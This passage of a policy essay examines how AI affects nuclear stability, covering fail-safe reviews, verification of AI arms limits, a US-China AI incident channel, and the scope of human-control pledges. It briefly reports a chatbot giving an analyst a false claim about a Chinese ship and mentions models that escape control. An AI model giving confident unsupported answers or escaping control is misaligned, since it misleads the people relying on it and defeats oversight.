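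Fail-safe reviews would cover a state's entire nuclear weapons system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a state protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Any nuclear-armed state could conduct one without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

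Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that these assumptions hold once AI is involved. Reviewers would therefore have to trace which AI tools supply information to officers and leaders, including tools outside the nuclear forces. Reviews would also have to be more frequent, because developers release new models every few months and a review every five or ten years would mostly examine software no longer in use.

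No published study measures how much such reviews reduce the risk of war, and a government can keep the results secret or ignore them. Kimball would also require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. That would give legislators something to check, but it would do little to reassure a rival that couldn't see the results.

### Agreements between rivals

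Limits on AI-aided counterforce would address the fear of a disarming strike, which can be dangerous even if no such strike is possible. They would also be the hardest to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. One banned Soviet missile looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable way to measure what software will do, and a program that finds trucks in satellite images can probably learn to find missile launchers.

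Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying whether states could limit the computing power used for military AI. They hypothesize that computing power tracks specific dangers more closely in military systems than in AI generally. This hypothesis would need careful testing, because software that spots launchers in radar images may need much less computing power than a chatbot. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research serves civilian and military purposes. They concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest that states might start by telling each other more about their military AI.

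States could limit physical equipment more easily, since inspectors can count interceptors and missiles. In AI Frontiers, Singer called for regulating hypersonic weapons, partly for this reason, though AI accounts for little of the danger from them. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A government that did not plan to launch on warning would have much less reason to act on a false alarm, whether or not AI had caused it. But states that rely on silos would find this hard. Kimball also says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

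Incident channels have made more progress. After the Washington summit of 23–25 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports these agreements, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel.

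A channel would help after an error had affected the other side. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Washington could have used one to explain that the intelligence was wrong, though the explanation might not have been convincing. Fujimoto and Benz point out that states usually settle misunderstandings by presenting evidence, which is difficult when nobody can say why an AI system failed or promise that it won't fail again.

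The Chinese list does not define an AI incident, so the channel might deal mainly with cyberattacks or with models that escape control. A channel also does not help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What the human-control pledges cover

Governments have focused mostly on a different measure, promises that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. These promises differ in wording and legal force.

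| Pledge | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France and Britain, policy | National statements | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Written but non-binding | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Statement of policy in law | Human action in carrying out the president's decision |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Non-binding, with no nuclear-armed state in favour | All of nuclear command, control and communications |
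| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Written list of outcomes | AI dialogue and incident channel, but no pledge of human control |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | A US official's spoken account | "Major" military actions |

The American law is narrower than people often suppose. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* opens by endorsing the "considered use" of AI in early warning, planning and the modelling of weapons. It then declares a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It sets no penalty and requires no report. President Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, but Congress left out those that inform them.

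Biden and Xi's statement commits the United States and China to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), but it doesn't define control.

That UN resolution goes much further, demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system and urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. Its preamble also covers problems that arise before the launch decision, such as false AI outputs, automation bias and shorter decision times. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

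According to RSIS, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond nuclear command, a common complaint among people who worry about AI in conventional forces.

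The United States has also become less willing to support broader rules. In 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on military AI in general, but in 2025 it opposed a similar one, which the United Nations recorded as passing by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "centralized control over a critical technology". In November 2026 opposition from the United States and Russia weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons and left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

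The most recent promise, made when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, is also the vaguest. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave two versions of it in a television interview, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that people would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first could cover the choice of every target, while the second might require only one person's approval at the start of a war. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. By 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military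 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Why a launch pledge is not enough, and why it still helps

American forces could have kept all of these promises while preparing to board the Chinese ship, since people made every decision. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning could also keep them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on AI assessments, or had too little time to do otherwise.

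Singer warns in AI Frontiers against "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. He would rather reduce the incentives for arms racing, improve defences, and teach political and military leaders what AI can and can't do. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment provides some support for teaching leaders about AI.

But a pledge is worth something if there is any real chance that a leader would automate a launch. In the earlier example of a threat against NATO, the chance of nuclear use was 2.5% if Putin kept the decision and 41% if he automated it. If there were a 1% chance that he would automate it, the overall chance would be about 2.9%:

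0.99 × 2.5% + 0.01 × 41% ≈ 2.9%

A pledge that halved the chance of automation would remove about half of that increase. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an unlikely choice can matter if it is dangerous enough. They also suggest that a pledge would be most useful from Russia, which, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, has not made one.

A pledge might also be a basis for more detailed rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements should turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The French and British formula would be a good starting point because it covers the information behind a decision. A government could put it into practice by promising that separate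 software would interpret the data from each kind of sensor, that officers could always see the original readings, and that leaders would know which intelligence AI had helped to write.

Rivals could not easily check such promises. Each state still has a reason to want the others to keep them, because a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could kill Americans. Fujimoto and Benz similarly argue that a country may be safer if its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

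### Objections to changing the priority

The most obvious objection is that AI developers have little influence over nuclear arsenals. They don't decide how many missiles a country has or how quickly it plans to fire them, and they can't settle a dispute over Taiwan. This is a good reason not to expect an AI company to solve nuclear instability, but it is a weaker objection to tests and contract terms, which concern the company's own product. Outside groups can also have some influence. Encode, an advocacy group, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped Congress develop parts of section 1638.

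Governments also hold most of the relevant information. A developer can't see how a warning centre uses its model, and an outside researcher may not even know that the centre uses one. But secrecy also limits tests of whether a model could help someone acquire weapons, and Anthropic has worked with the government on those. Much of the danger from AI arises in ordinary intelligence and conventional targeting, which are secret but much less closely guarded than nuclear command.

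Another objection is that when someone wants to build a bomb, the model's output is the hazard and its developer can remove that hazard by making the model refuse, whereas in military use the hazard depends on what people do with the output. The chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship was also an output, so the contrast is not quite so sharp. But refusal would not have been a good remedy, because the analyst had a legitimate question and needed an accurate answer or an admission that the evidence didn't support one.

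Finally, a classifier that guards against the acquisition of nuclear weapons takes little compute compared with the model it protects, and it rarely gets in the way of ordinary users. Even if instability is the greater danger, a safety team might reduce more risk by working on acquisition. Suppose that instability accounts for 90% of the nuclear harm that AI adds and acquisition for 10%. If a year's work could reduce either the harm from instability by 0.1% or the harm from acquisition by 2%, it would remove 0.09% of the total harm in the first case and 0.2% in the second, so the team should choose acquisition.

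Nobody has measured these percentages, but the easiest safeguards against acquisition already exist, so another year of work on them may achieve less than the first did. Tests of how analysts use AI have barely begun, so early work on them may be unusually productive. This supports keeping the existing safeguards and putting more of any new effort into instability.

### Whether the two agendas compete

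The two kinds of work mostly need different specialists. Tests for acquisition need nuclear engineers and people who know how weapons work. Tests for instability need intelligence analysts, former commanders and psychologists who study trust in machines. Both need people with security clearances who can design good AI evaluations. Such people are scarce, so training more of them would help both kinds of work. The Institute for Security and Technology took a group of nuclear-policy specialists to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week in 2026. Murphy (2026) argues in *Two Black Boxes* that nuclear-policy specialists and AI developers urgently need to understand each other's fields.

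Work on instability and work on acquisition compete more directly for money. Singer lists Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the Carnegie Corporation and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war, and Anthropic and the NNSA have also worked on safeguards against acquisition. But he thinks much of the existing money goes to studies of whether AI would choose to launch, so funders could replace some of those studies with more realistic tests without taking money from work on acquisition.

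Access to government could be a more serious source of conflict. A developer needs officials' help to test whether its models contain dangerous nuclear knowledge, and it could lose that help in a dispute over the terms of military use. It might therefore avoid criticising how the military uses its models. Governments could reduce this pressure by having separate bodies handle testing and military use, so that a dispute with the Pentagon would not end a company's work with the Department of Energy.

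Some measures would help limit both the spread of weapons and instability between nuclear-armed states. Better checks on AI-assisted intelligence would prevent false accusations about secret weapons programmes and make true ones more believable. Stronger cybersecurity would protect both warhead designs and command networks.

The two aims could clash over satellite surveillance, because software that finds secret enrichment plants could also help find mobile missiles. But an enrichment plant stays where it is, so an inspector can work with images that are several days old, while an attacker needs to know within minutes where a launcher is. Commercial satellite companies could therefore delay their images of missile patrol areas without harming inspections much, although governments with their own satellites would still have fresh images.
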